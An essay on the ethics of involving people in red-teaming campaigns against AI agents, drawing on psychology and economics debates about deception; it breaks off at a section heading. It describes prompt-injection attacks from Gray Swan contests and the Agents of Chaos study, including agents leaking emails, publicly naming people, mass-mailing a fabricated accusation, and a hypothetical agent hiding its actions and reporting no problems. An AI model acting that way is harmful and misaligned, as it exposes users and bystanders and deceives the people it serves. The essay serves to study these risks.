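# Ethical oversight of human participants in red-teaming campaigns against AI agents

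## Who takes part in a red-teaming campaign against an AI agent, and who else is affected?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Armies and computer security firms have long used it, and AI developers now apply it to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A red-teaming campaign is an organised effort with a start and an end, recruited participants, and written rules of engagement that set out what they may attack and how. The organiser is the laboratory, company, university or public body that runs the campaign and is responsible for it.

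Red-teamers deceive the agent by posing as its owner, inventing emergencies and planting false instructions in documents it will read. They could hardly test its defences otherwise. The ethical question here is how a campaign treats people. Some may read disturbing material for days. Others may believe they have joined a different sort of study, or may hear from an agent without having agreed to anything. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s, and economists since somewhat later, about whether researchers may deceive the people they study and what they owe those people afterwards. Much of that argument applies to red teaming.

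Early red teaming of language models mostly meant typing prompts into a chatbot until it produced something its developer had prohibited. The resulting text could upset the person who read it, but it reached no one else unless someone shared it. Agents, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues write in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), "do not merely describe actions, they perform them". If an agent has a working email account, a successful attack can make it send a message to a real person, and the red-teamer may not know who that person is.

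The most common worry about agents is indirect prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards institute, also calls agent hijacking. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while it works, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and the agent reads the planted message and then forwards a file or deletes an appointment. Because the attack happens during a task the user set, it first affects the user and the user's correspondents. Outsiders with no link to the test can also be affected. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the research group's site.

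### The four roles

People come into contact with a campaign in four ways, which differ mainly in what the person has agreed to and knows.

| Role | Who this is | What the person knows | What the person risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | Someone who knowingly attacks the agent, for pay, for prizes or out of interest | That the campaign exists and what it tests, though often not which model is under attack | Distressing material, long hours, trouble for breaking the rules of engagement |
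| Role-player | Someone whom the organiser recruits to act as the agent's owner, user or colleague | That a study is going on, but perhaps not its purpose or which events are attacks | Stress when things go wrong, loss of private data, resentment on learning the truth |
| Unwitting target | Someone whom the organiser deliberately tests without telling them beforehand | Nothing until the organiser explains, if it does | Embarrassment, self-reproach, consequences at work |
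| Bystander | Someone outside the campaign whom the agent or an attack reaches although the organiser did not intend to test them | Nothing, and perhaps never anything | Alarm, wasted time, exposure of messages, damage to reputation or property |

The organiser intends to test an unwitting target but not a bystander. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a clerk a fraudulent request. She is an unwitting target if the organiser arranged the message to see what she would do, and a bystander if the agent took her address from an old email. The harm to her may be the same in either case. But if the organiser chose to test her, it can be asked to justify that choice, to limit what happens to her and to tell her about it later. It can protect a bystander only by foreseeing that the agent might write to someone like her.

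Role-players are harder to classify. The organiser usually knows their names and pays them, which makes them easy to look after, but what happens to them may differ a good deal from what they agreed to.

### Consent, deception and review

The terms for discussing these people come from research ethics. In the United States, the field's founding text is the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after the scandal of the Tuskegee study. In that study, government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. Beneficence requires them to keep harm as low as they can and to weigh what remains against the expected benefit. Justice requires that the burdens of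 research not fall on one group while another enjoys the results. All three apply fairly easily to a red-teaming campaign. For example, a company raises a question of justice when it pays people modestly to read vile text so that its customers don't have to, even if those people all signed consent forms.

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after learning what will happen and what might go wrong. Deception means causing a participant to believe something false about the study. Non-disclosure means withholding information without stating anything false, and many researchers regard it as less serious. For example, an organiser practises non-disclosure if it tells role-players "we are studying how people work with an assistant" but doesn't mention the attacks. If it adds that nothing unusual will happen, it deceives them. In a debriefing afterwards, the organiser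 tells participants what it did and why, and deals with the effects on them.

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before the research starts. In the US it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and it works under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Much of its work depends on whether a study poses more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than daily life or routine examinations. A study that poses no more than minimal risk can qualify for lighter review, and under further conditions the board may let researchers leave out some or all of the usual consent. This test is harder to apply to an agent with a live email account than to a questionnaire, because nobody can list in advance everyone the agent might email.

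### Prize contests

The largest campaigns by number of people are public contests. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run them since September 2024 on a website called the Arena, where anyone can try to win money by making AI systems break their rules. Entrants come from varied backgrounds. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that the best early performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, and that the community grew to about 15,000 people, based on membership of its chat server.

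The contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 was the first large one to focus on agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools, a harmful goal and a definition of success, and released them in four weekly waves. In one scenario, entrants had to make a medical assistant hand over another patient's records. In another, they had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though its instructions gave the user's age as 14. Entrants could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting text in data that it would read. Software judged each submission first, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes.

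Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Indirect injections worked far more often than direct ones (27.1 per cent against 5.7 per cent), which helps to explain why later contests concentrated on them. Prizes totalled 171,800 dollars. Many people tried the contest once and left, but the average of around 900 attempts per person in a month gives some idea of how repetitive the work can be for those who stay.

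Entrants knew they were attacking an AI system and that others would study the results. Gray Swan, in *Agent Red Teaming*, told them their attacks would help developers prepare for real situations, and promised not to train its own defences on those attacks. The organisers hid the models' names, so entrants did not know which models they faced, and some of those models were not yet public. Hiding the names is a mild and familiar form of non-disclosure. It keeps the comparison between models fair, and it is hard to see how it could hurt anybody.

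The important feature of this contest for research ethics is that the agent's tools were simulated, so a successful attack changed nothing outside the platform. Red-teamers are therefore the only people the design puts at risk, mainly through what they read and write. The prohibited material in the 2025 contest included malicious code and scams, which most adults can bear. Other Arena contests have asked for violent content, and it is less clear that most adults can bear that.

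Gray Swan followed it with a contest on indirect prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants with recorded attacks made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for $40,000 in prizes. It also reports that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Entrants now had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to its user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message causes the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user then misses the deadline without knowing why.

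The user in that scenario is a few lines of prefilled conversation. In a live campaign the user is a real person, who understands less of what is happening the better the attack is. A contest can therefore measure whether an attack on an agent succeeds, but not how the people around the agent react when it does. Organisers who want to study those reactions need role-players or unwitting targets, and involving them creates obligations that contest organisers do not have.

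The injection contest has become a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer that later entered its own model, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. A larger version with 300,000 dollars in prizes followed in October 2026. Reflection describes it as a test of production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent in commercial use. By early December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 Arena contests of all kinds and more than a million dollars in prizes paid. The newest had run from 16 to 27 November.

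The people who take part have changed as the targets have become harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company has responded by training newcomers. It added beginners' challenges and certificates, and in its *Latest News* it described the redesigned site as more accessible to people of all backgrounds. Top performers may be invited to work on tests for clients. An organiser who recruits this way will meet people ranging from security professionals to undergraduates who have never done it before, with very different ideas of what taking part will involve.

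Containment has also become a larger part of the design. Gray Swan builds realistic environments, has staff and outsiders try to break out of them, and monitors the agents for signs of escape. Contest rules require a person to operate each agent under test, and they bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent from that contest and later ones. These rules imply that simulation does not remove all risk to bystanders. The company also runs private contests for AI laboratories, sometimes with models that lack their usual safeguards. It vets the red-teamers in these contests and has them sign nondisclosure agreements, which protect the laboratory but may also leave red-teamers unsure whom they can talk to about what they have seen.

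### A live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) illustrates the other way of running a campaign. Shapira and colleagues, whose lead group was mostly at Northeastern University in Boston, ran six agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. The agents talked with people and with one another on Discord, a chat service. They also had working email accounts and could run almost any command on their machines. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers but did not stop the agents' emails from reaching whoever they were addressed to.

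The organisers invited everyone in the laboratory and interested collaborators, and twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Participation was voluntary, and several attackers appear to be among the paper's authors. Few red-teamers would understand the systems better. But because the laboratory is also a workplace, a junior member may find it harder to decline a colleague's invitation than a stranger would to ignore an online contest.

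Before the attacks began, the organisers gave the agents the names of other laboratory members and told them to send each one a greeting. The agents had to find the addresses themselves, and when an agent failed, the researchers corrected it over Discord. The replies, which were friendlier than expected, left other people's correspondence in the agents' mailboxes, and the attackers then tried to extract it.

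One tester, who did not own the agent Ash, told it he was in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records listing senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent disclosed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting. The emails Ash disclosed were real, but the damage was presumably slight because the recipient was a colleague testing the system who had no wish to misuse it. Still, the people who had written to Ash lost control over who read their messages.

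Another test in the same study found much the same weakness with less risk to anyone. The researchers created an agent for a fictional owner, "Daniel Varga", and planted an invented social security number and bank account in his email. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but disclosed it when an attacker asked for the whole email. A campaign can learn most of what it needs to know about leaks by using invented personal data.

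Ash also posted an account of its first week of emailing on Discord and on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the Discord channel that this felt like a violation of privacy, and Shapira and colleagues agree that it was. They also describe what Alex did next as an attack. Alex rejected every remedy and demanded a larger one, until Ash agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had no part in the dispute. Within one conversation, Alex had gone from being exposed without permission to acting as a red-teamer. An outside reader cannot tell how much of Alex's distress was real, and an organiser watching the channel might not have been able to either.

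Owners, too, sometimes knew less than the attackers, and for a while two of them were more or less role-players, though nobody had recruited them as such. One panicked and took an agent offline because two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, when a user had been prompting them every few messages. Another lost his agent's email set-up, which had taken a long time to get working, after a colleague persuaded the agent to reset it to protect a secret. He had to reinstall it by hand.

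The case that reached the most people happened after the two weeks had ended. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, told the agent that a man named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews, and instructed it to warn everyone it could. The name is presumably invented, since Haman is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people too. The accusation stayed off Moltbook only because Ash's account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants wrote to the researcher to ask about the message, and some complained of spam.

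The recipients are hard to classify. In one sense they were bystanders, because the researcher was testing the agent and had no interest in how they would respond. But she involved them deliberately by ordering the mailing, and some had volunteered for the earlier part of the study, though presumably not to receive what looked like news of an antisemitic threat. If the message had named a real man, the test would have defamed him to everyone on the list.

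*Agents of Chaos* is a collection of case studies by a friendly group of specialists, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen or how badly a stranger would take them. It does show that a test can reach people through mailboxes, public posts and broadcasts, and that none of these routes required a sophisticated attack.

### The example campaign

In a hypothetical case, a company has built an office agent that reads and answers email, keeps a calendar and handles files. The company pays 40 red-teamers to attack the agent for two weeks so that it can find weaknesses before customers do. The red-teamers know the campaign's purpose and have agreed to its rules of engagement. The agent has a live email account because the company has found that attacks on a simulated one miss too many weaknesses.

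Ten role-players use the agent during the same two weeks to book travel, answer letters and arrange meetings. They believe that the study is about usability. The organiser has let them believe this because it wants to see what ordinary users notice, and people who expect an attack check messages more carefully. On the fourth day, a red-teamer sends the agent an email with hidden instructions. The agent cancels one role-player's meeting, forwards her notes to an address she has never seen, and reports no problems. She sees that the meeting is missing from her calendar and assumes that she pressed the wrong button. The agent has also emailed a hotel receptionist, whose address was in a booking confirmation, and asked him to confirm a guest's card details. He has never heard of the company and is wondering whether to reply.

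## When is it acceptable to deceive a research participant?

In the example campaign, a role-player blamed herself for a missing meeting that a stranger's attack had cancelled. The organiser could have spared her this by telling her about the attacks, but it would then have learned less about what ordinary users notice. Psychologists have often faced the same choice. They argue most about an experiment that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961.

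### Milgram's obedience experiment

Milgram wanted to find out how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when someone in authority told them to. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), he used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory and learning. He paid them $4.50 each for turning up. Each man met an accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The two drew slips for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

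The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to past "Danger: Severe Shock". He had to test the learner's memory for pairs of words and give a shock one step stronger after each wrong answer. The machine was fake, but every teacher received a real 45-volt sample shock to convince him it worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The experimenter ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

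Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, and the other 14 refused to go on at some point between 300 and 375 volts. Fourteen psychology students at Yale had predicted that at most three people in a hundred would reach the last switch.

Most of the men seem to have believed in the shocks. When Milgram asked how painful the last few had been, their average rating was 13.42 out of 14. He describes men sweating, trembling, stuttering and digging their fingernails into their flesh, and calls such reactions characteristic of the experiment. Fourteen of the men laughed nervously. Three lost control of the laughter, one so violently that the experimenter had to halt the session.

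Critics have questioned how many participants were fooled. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, cites a later questionnaire in which 80.1 per cent said they had fully or probably believed that the shocks were real, but also quotes a man who reasoned that the researchers would not risk trouble by seriously hurting anyone. Even sceptical teachers could not be certain, because the learner was behind a wall, and wondering whether they were torturing somebody would have been unpleasant.

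### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

The psychologist Diana Baumrind responded within a year in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), arguing that participants have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist. She thought that procedures that made people lose dignity, self-esteem or trust in rational authority were probably the most harmful in the long run, and that a researcher who used them had to plan carefully how to make amends. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she also thought the men's anxiety was reason enough to stop the experiment. She accepted that a medical trial may have to harm some participants because there is no other way to test a treatment, but she denied that social psychology offered comparable benefits.

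Milgram replied that he had not expected such extreme tension, and that the people he asked beforehand had not expected so much obedience. He also cited a questionnaire he had sent to participants with an account of the results. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43 per cent answered that they were very glad to have taken part and 40 per cent that they were glad. Only 1.3 per cent were sorry or very sorry, and the answers differed little between those who had obeyed and those who had not. The Open University's *The case for the defence* reports that a psychiatrist found no sign of lasting harm in the participants he examined. Milgram also argued that he had respected participants' dignity by treating them as people capable of choosing, since everyone who came to the laboratory was free to accept or reject the experimenter's orders.

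Parts of this reply no longer hold up. Russell reports from archival research that Milgram told the National Science Foundation in his January 1961 funding proposal to expect "extreme tension", because he had already seen it in a pilot that his students ran. The tension may have surprised him during the pilot, but it can't have done so when the official sessions began in August. Some participants warned him that the strain was dangerous for people who hadn't been examined by a doctor. He never introduced medical screening, and one man later told him that he had had a mild heart attack since taking part. The psychiatrist saw only some of the participants, and Yale had insisted on the check out of concern for its reputation.

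The argument from dignity has a different fault. The men could choose whether to press the switch, but they did not know that this choice was the test, so they could not choose whether to be tested on it.

### From one experiment to a habit

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, was more concerned with the profession than with Milgram. In *Human use of human subjects* (Kelman, 1967), he complained that his colleagues had come to use deception without question, and that it had become a game "often played with great skill and virtuosity" (quoted in The Psychologist). He did not want to abolish deception, because he thought psychologists probably could not study many important problems without it, at least with the methods they then had. He urged them to develop other methods, such as asking people to act out a situation knowingly.

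Psychologists continued to deceive participants after his complaint. *Deception in Experiments*, a review by the psychologist Hertwig and the economist Ortmann, collected figures on how often studies in leading journals used deception. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, about half of the articles involved deception in 1965 and 73 per cent in 1978. The share fell to about 30 per cent in 1989 and then levelled off at between a third and two-fifths. In another leading journal, 63 of the 117 studies published in 2002 used deception. By then researchers seldom hired actors as Milgram had, and more often used bogus devices, which computers had made easy to produce.

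Baumrind returned to the subject in *Research Using Intentional Deception* (1985), where she argued that deception can wrong participants even if it causes them no distress. Researchers hold a position of trust, she wrote, and when they deceive participants they violate their right to decide for themselves whether to take part. They also fail in their duties to protect participants and to be trustworthy. But she did not object to all withholding of information, and she accepted that leaving something out is not in itself deception.

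Between them, Baumrind and Kelman argued that deception harms people, overrides their choices and damages trust in research. Evidence against one of these objections may have no bearing on the others.

### Harm

The main argument for deception is that some behaviour disappears when participants know that researchers are studying it. People who know that an experiment is about conformity try not to conform. Emergencies are too rare to wait for, so psychologists who study when bystanders help have to stage them. Defenders add that participants hardly mind. Hertwig and Ortmann describe the evidence that Allan Kimmel, a prominent defender, relied on in 1998. Deceived participants seldom regretted taking part, and in some studies they reported more enjoyment and more educational benefit than people in honest experiments. College students were also less critical of deception than members of ethics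 committees.

The same review also contains much evidence on the other side. In a 1983 experiment by Allen, only the deceived participants rated the study as worthless and would not have recommended it to a friend. In 1991 Oliansky reported that some people were severely distressed after wrongly believing they had control over another participant. In 1987 Finney repeated a well-known conformity experiment in which people judge the length of lines. The deceived participants were more depressed, hostile and anxious than the rest, but they were still willing to take part in research and thought the study had scientific value. An organiser who asked them only whether they would come back would not have learned how they felt.

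These results conflict partly because the lies were so different. Marcella Boynton, David Portnoy and Blair Johnson found little sign of harm in an experiment published in 2013, but they tested the mild deceptions that are routine in psychology laboratories. Their result is reassuring about lies such as a false score on a puzzle, though it has little bearing on lies that leave a man thinking he may have killed someone.

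The timing of the surveys is another problem. According to The Psychologist, participants filled them in well after learning the purpose of the research, so the explanation influenced their answers. A participant who thinks he has given 450-volt shocks, and then hears that he has helped science, has good reason to decide that it was worthwhile. Milgram suspected that whatever had allowed people to obey also helped them to justify it later. Haslam and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, examined participants' responses in the Yale archive and concluded that people were happy because the experimenter had convinced them that they were serving a worthy cause. Many participants had also left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake.

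The survey therefore shows that few people thought of themselves as damaged once they had heard Milgram's account of the experiment. It can't show how they would have felt without that account, and the average response doesn't help the few who were sorry they had taken part. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, mentions reports of lasting trauma after an unpublished repetition of the experiment in Melbourne in the 1970s. Mild deception probably does little harm to most people, but a realistic deception that makes participants think they have hurt somebody can seriously harm a few. For an organiser, what participants will believe is happening matters more than the number of false statements in the design.

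### Choice

Participants who are satisfied after a deceptive study would not necessarily have agreed beforehand to take part. The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, acknowledged this in its 1982 guidance. Athabasca University's *Principle E* reproduces the discussion, in which the serious dilemma is that participants might have declined if they had known the truth.

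In many studies, participants would almost certainly not have refused to take part if they had known the truth. Few people would refuse to fill in a questionnaire because the researcher was interested in a different question from the one she named. But some facts do affect the decision, and deception may be one of them. Hertwig and Ortmann cite a 1973 survey by Epstein and colleagues in which people mentioned deception more often than any other reason for withdrawing from an experiment, except danger to themselves.

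Milgram overlooked this in an undated note, quoted by Russell, in which he imagined a version of his experiment with real shocks. A volunteer would serve as the learner for perhaps 100 dollars. He would know that the shocks could reach 450 volts and be extremely painful, and he could do anything he liked to have them stopped. Milgram thought this could be ethical and guessed that the results would hardly change. The learner would give full consent, but Milgram did not mention telling the teachers, whose distress had caused the controversy, what the experiment was about.

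The objection that deception denies people a choice about taking part is therefore serious if they would have declined had they known what the researcher was hiding, and slight otherwise. Treating participants better in the laboratory does not answer this objection, and neither does a high score on a satisfaction survey.

### Trust

Kelman feared that deception would lead participants to distrust psychologists in general, so that the more research psychologists did, the harder it would become. Economists forbid deception mainly to protect the pool of participants they share. The evidence on attitudes is mixed. Among the studies Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed, one from 1992 found that negative attitudes towards psychological research had not increased after decades of deception. Another, from 1970, found that people who had taken part in deception experiments thought less of experiments and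 cared less about following instructions.

Deception may also damage a red-teaming organiser's relationship with its participants. Hertwig and Ortmann describe negotiation experiments in which players who found out that a partner had lied wanted less to do with that partner, and some gave up money to punish the lie. This risk matters more to a company that misleads its own employees, or people it hopes to recruit for another campaign, than to a psychologist who may never see a participant again.

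### The psychologists' conditions, and a way to ask permission

Section 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's 2002 ethics code permits deception only if the study has significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value and effective alternatives without deception are not feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

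Milgram's experiment would violate the American Psychological Association's current code on distress alone, because he expected participants to feel extreme tension and hid its cause. The code does less to protect participants' choice about whether to take part. The 1992 version prohibited deception about any significant aspect of a study that would affect people's willingness to participate, and gave discomfort and unpleasant emotional experiences as examples. The 2002 version narrowed this to deception about pain and severe distress, so a study can now meet every condition in section 8.07 even if some participants would have refused to join had they known the truth.

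*Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), by the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller, proposes authorised deception as a way to restore part of the participant's choice. Before people agree to take part, researchers tell them that the description of the study is inaccurate in some respect, that this is necessary for valid results and that an explanation will follow. Researchers may not misdescribe the risks. Participants do not know which statement is false, but anyone who does not want to be misled can decline. This is weaker than full informed consent, because participants cannot consider the information withheld from them. However, those who take part have agreed in advance to be deceived, so they have less reason to resent it afterwards.

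Warning participants about deception does not necessarily spoil an experiment. In 2010, Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested this with the placebo effect, in which people feel relief because they falsely believe they have received a treatment. Volunteers who had authorised the deception showed about as much relief from pain induced in the laboratory as volunteers who had received no warning.

Older experiments are less reassuring. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight in which participants learned something about the deception in advance. When researchers said only that some experiments involve deception, or that this one might, behaviour mostly stayed the same. When participants received a detailed tip-off about the real purpose, it changed, though not on every measure. Finney's conformity experiment is the most instructive because it tested two warnings. People who heard that deception might occur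 behaved like those who had heard nothing, but people who heard that it would occur behaved differently. Wendler and Miller's wording is closer to the second warning, since it tells participants that they will be deceived but not how, so it could also change behaviour. Martin and Katz's result suggests that this wording can still work, at least in studies of pain relief. It is less clear whether it works when the researcher wants to know how alert people are.

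### The ten role-players

The organiser of the example campaign let its ten role-players believe that they had joined a usability study. That is half true, but a reasonable person would assume from it that nobody was going to attack her calendar. Hertwig and Ortmann note that researchers disagree about whether exploiting such an assumption is deception. They mention another possible definition, by which a participant has been deceived if she feels misled after hearing the full explanation, as the woman with the missing meeting probably would.

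It is safer, then, to treat the case as deception and apply the conditions to it. The campaign is clearly valuable, but only the part that requires the role-players not to know about the attacks can justify deceiving them. The organiser can learn whether hidden instructions can hijack the agent without misleading anyone, because employees who know about the attacks could set it the same tasks. Only finding out what users notice requires people who don't know, and ten are too few to estimate precisely how often users notice an attack. If three of them did, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 7 to 65 per cent. Ten people can still reveal how users misread an attack, as that woman did. This is useful to a company designing warnings, but the benefit is modest and can justify only minor deception.

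Some concealment seems necessary. Role-players who knew that an email with hidden instructions would arrive on the fourth day would look for it, and the experiments with detailed tip-offs suggest that their behaviour would change. Hiding the very possibility of attacks is much harder to defend. Many real customers of an office agent will have read that attackers can hijack it, so role-players who are unaware of the danger are less realistic in that respect. The organiser could tell them that it is studying everyday work with the agent, including errors and security problems, and that it may stage some of these without saying which. This might make them a little more watchful, which the organiser could test beforehand by showing a simulated inbox to a few hundred people online and giving half of them the warning.

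The organiser could also replace the present arrangement with authorised deception, keeping the usability story but telling participants that part of the description is deliberately inaccurate. Finney's result suggests that such a definite announcement may put people more on guard than a general remark about staged problems, which also contains nothing false. For these role-players, honest non-disclosure therefore looks better than authorised deception, which is the fallback if a trial shows that the general remark spoils the results.

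The condition about distress is easy to meet for a cancelled meeting, but not for everything that 40 red-teamers might think of. One of them could have the agent send a role-player a threat, or a message that appears to dismiss her from her job. The organiser can reasonably expect no severe distress only if the rules of engagement prohibit such content and somebody watches for it. The organiser also has to learn from the first few days. Once a type of attack has badly upset a role-player, the organiser can no longer call that reaction unexpected, just as Milgram could not after his pilot.

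Under section 8.07, the organiser could wait until the end of the two weeks to explain, but the woman would then spend ten days thinking she had been careless. That delay is tolerable if she has only lost a meeting, but not if she starts apologising to her manager. Her right to withdraw her data is harder to honour because her notes are now at a red-teamer's address. The organiser can have them deleted only if it controls those addresses or has required the red-teamers to delete what they receive.

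The remaining question, which the 2002 code dropped, is whether the role-players would have refused had they known. Few people would turn down two weeks of paid office work because somebody might tamper with the agent, but more would hesitate if they knew that strangers might read their notes and letters. The organiser should therefore always disclose that risk, and can reduce it by giving role-players invented documents to work with. To find out what else would put people off, the organiser can describe the whole campaign, including the attacks, to 20 similar people who will not be taking part, and ask each whether they would join. If several say no because of something that the real role-players will not be told, the organiser has to tell the role-players about it or remove it from the design.

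## Why do economists ban deception, and does their reason apply to red teaming?

Psychologists' conditions on deception mostly protect the person being deceived. Experimental economists, who study how people bargain, gamble and share money in a laboratory, ban deception entirely, mainly because someone who has caught one researcher lying may not believe the next.

*What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) traces the ban on deception to Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician active in the 1950s and 1960s. Siegel held that researchers have to pay participants and that participants have to believe what researchers tell them. An economist who wants to know what risks people will take for $20 has to put $20 at stake, but the payment is of little use if participants suspect a trick, because they will respond to the trick they imagine.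 Vernon Smith and Charles Plott later helped make honesty a norm of the field.

Wilson (2014) writes in *The meaning of deceive in experimental economic science* that economists avoid deception because they want to draw sound conclusions from what participants do, "not out of any deontic aversion to dishonesty" (a belief that lying is wrong in itself). Many economists have moral objections as well. When Charness and colleagues asked experimental economists how unethical it is to deceive participants, the average answer was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a fifth of them chose 7.

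Journals are the main enforcers of the ban. In December 2020 the specialist journal *Experimental Economics* had a stated policy of not considering studies that use deception. Elsewhere the ban is informal. According to *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015), journals almost never publish papers that use explicit deception, and research that requires it almost never gets funding. Economists seem to comply. In a survey cited in *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002), economists estimated that they used deception in 0.17 of every ten experiments, or fewer than one in fifty.

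Laboratories also enforce the ban through their lists of volunteers. The experimental laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had two lists and promised volunteers on one of them that they would not be deceived. If a researcher got permission to deceive people from that list, the laboratory moved those volunteers to the other list afterwards.

### A reputation that laboratories share

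Economists regard participants' trust as a public good that everyone in the field uses and nobody owns. A researcher who deceives participants gets the whole benefit, usually a publication, while every laboratory that recruits the same students shares the loss of trust. Ortmann and Hertwig argued in 1997 that researchers who weigh their own benefits against harm that falls mostly on others will deceive too often, a problem economists call moral hazard. In 2001 Ortmann and Hertwig presented the ban on deception as one of four practices that psychologists could learn from.

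The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming contest. Suppose an hour's attempt has a 5 per cent chance of winning a $400 prize. The hour is worth an average of $20 (0.05 × $400) to a red-teamer who believes the rules. But suppose an earlier organiser misled her about what counted as a win, and she now thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the new contest's rules are true. If she expects to win nothing when they are false, the hour is worth $12 to her (0.6 × $20). If she could spend it on something worth $15 to her, her doubt would keep her out of a contest she would otherwise have entered.

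To get her back, the new organiser would have to persuade her that the rules are at least 75 per cent likely to be true, or else raise the prize to $500. If a different company misled her, the new organiser has to pay the extra $100 because of a lie it didn't tell. It may not know that attackers distrust it. Participants' distrust makes an economist's data unreliable, but in red teaming it is likely to bias the results in one direction, because fewer or less persistent attackers find fewer weaknesses and the agent looks safer than it is.

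Real red-teamers also enter contests for enjoyment, practice or standing among their peers, and a false rule about prizes reduces those rewards less than it reduces the expected prize money. A very skilled entrant with a 10 per cent chance of winning would still value an hour in the contest at $24 even if she doubted the prize, although her time is probably worth more too. The calculation shows how distrust could reduce participation, but data are needed to establish whether it does.

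### The argument against the ban

The economist Bonetti argued in 1998 that his colleagues had banned deception without much evidence that it did any harm. Ortmann and Hertwig report that he found little sign that deceived participants behaved differently later, and that he thought deception was useful because it distracts participants from what the researcher is measuring and so makes their behaviour more natural. His critics replied that he had underestimated the harm to other researchers, though they had no data either.

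One of Bonetti's examples was a 1994 experiment by Weimann on how people respond when others contribute a lot or a little to a common fund. Weimann had invented the others' contributions, and Bonetti thought such a study required deception. In 2000 Bardsley repeated it without deception. He told participants that only one of the situations they would face was real and would affect their pay, but not which one. Since any situation might be the real one, participants did best to treat each as real. A red-teaming organiser could likewise tell participants that some targets are decoys, without saying which, and that only successes against real targets earn prizes.

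Economists had hardly any deceived participants to study, so Ortmann and Hertwig looked for evidence in psychology. In conformity experiments, about 10 per cent of participants reported suspicion until the mid-1960s, compared with 40 to 60 per cent between 1967 and 1973, after psychologists had begun to use deception much more often. Suspicious participants conformed less than the others in 10 of 14 studies, with no significant difference in the remaining four. In Krupat and Garonzik's survey of 255 psychology students, a single experience of deception was enough to make people expect it in other studies.

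The public-good argument depends most on whether one researcher's deception harms other researchers, and the evidence is weakest on this point. The harm can be direct, when a deceived person volunteers for someone else's study, or it can spread by hearsay. Ortmann and Hertwig found some evidence of direct harm but little of harm by hearsay. They still concluded that economists should keep the ban, suggesting that hearsay is difficult to measure and that psychologists may have avoided its effects by recruiting beginners. In a survey of 242 American psychology departments with participant pools, 93 per cent recruited from introductory courses, whose students had not yet read about the famous deceptions.

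This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, hearsay could matter more in red teaming. Entrants to the Gray Swan contests share a chat server, and experienced people return from contest to contest. If an organiser refused to pay for a valid attack, thousands of potential entrants could hear about it within a day.

### Deceiving people to see whether they come back

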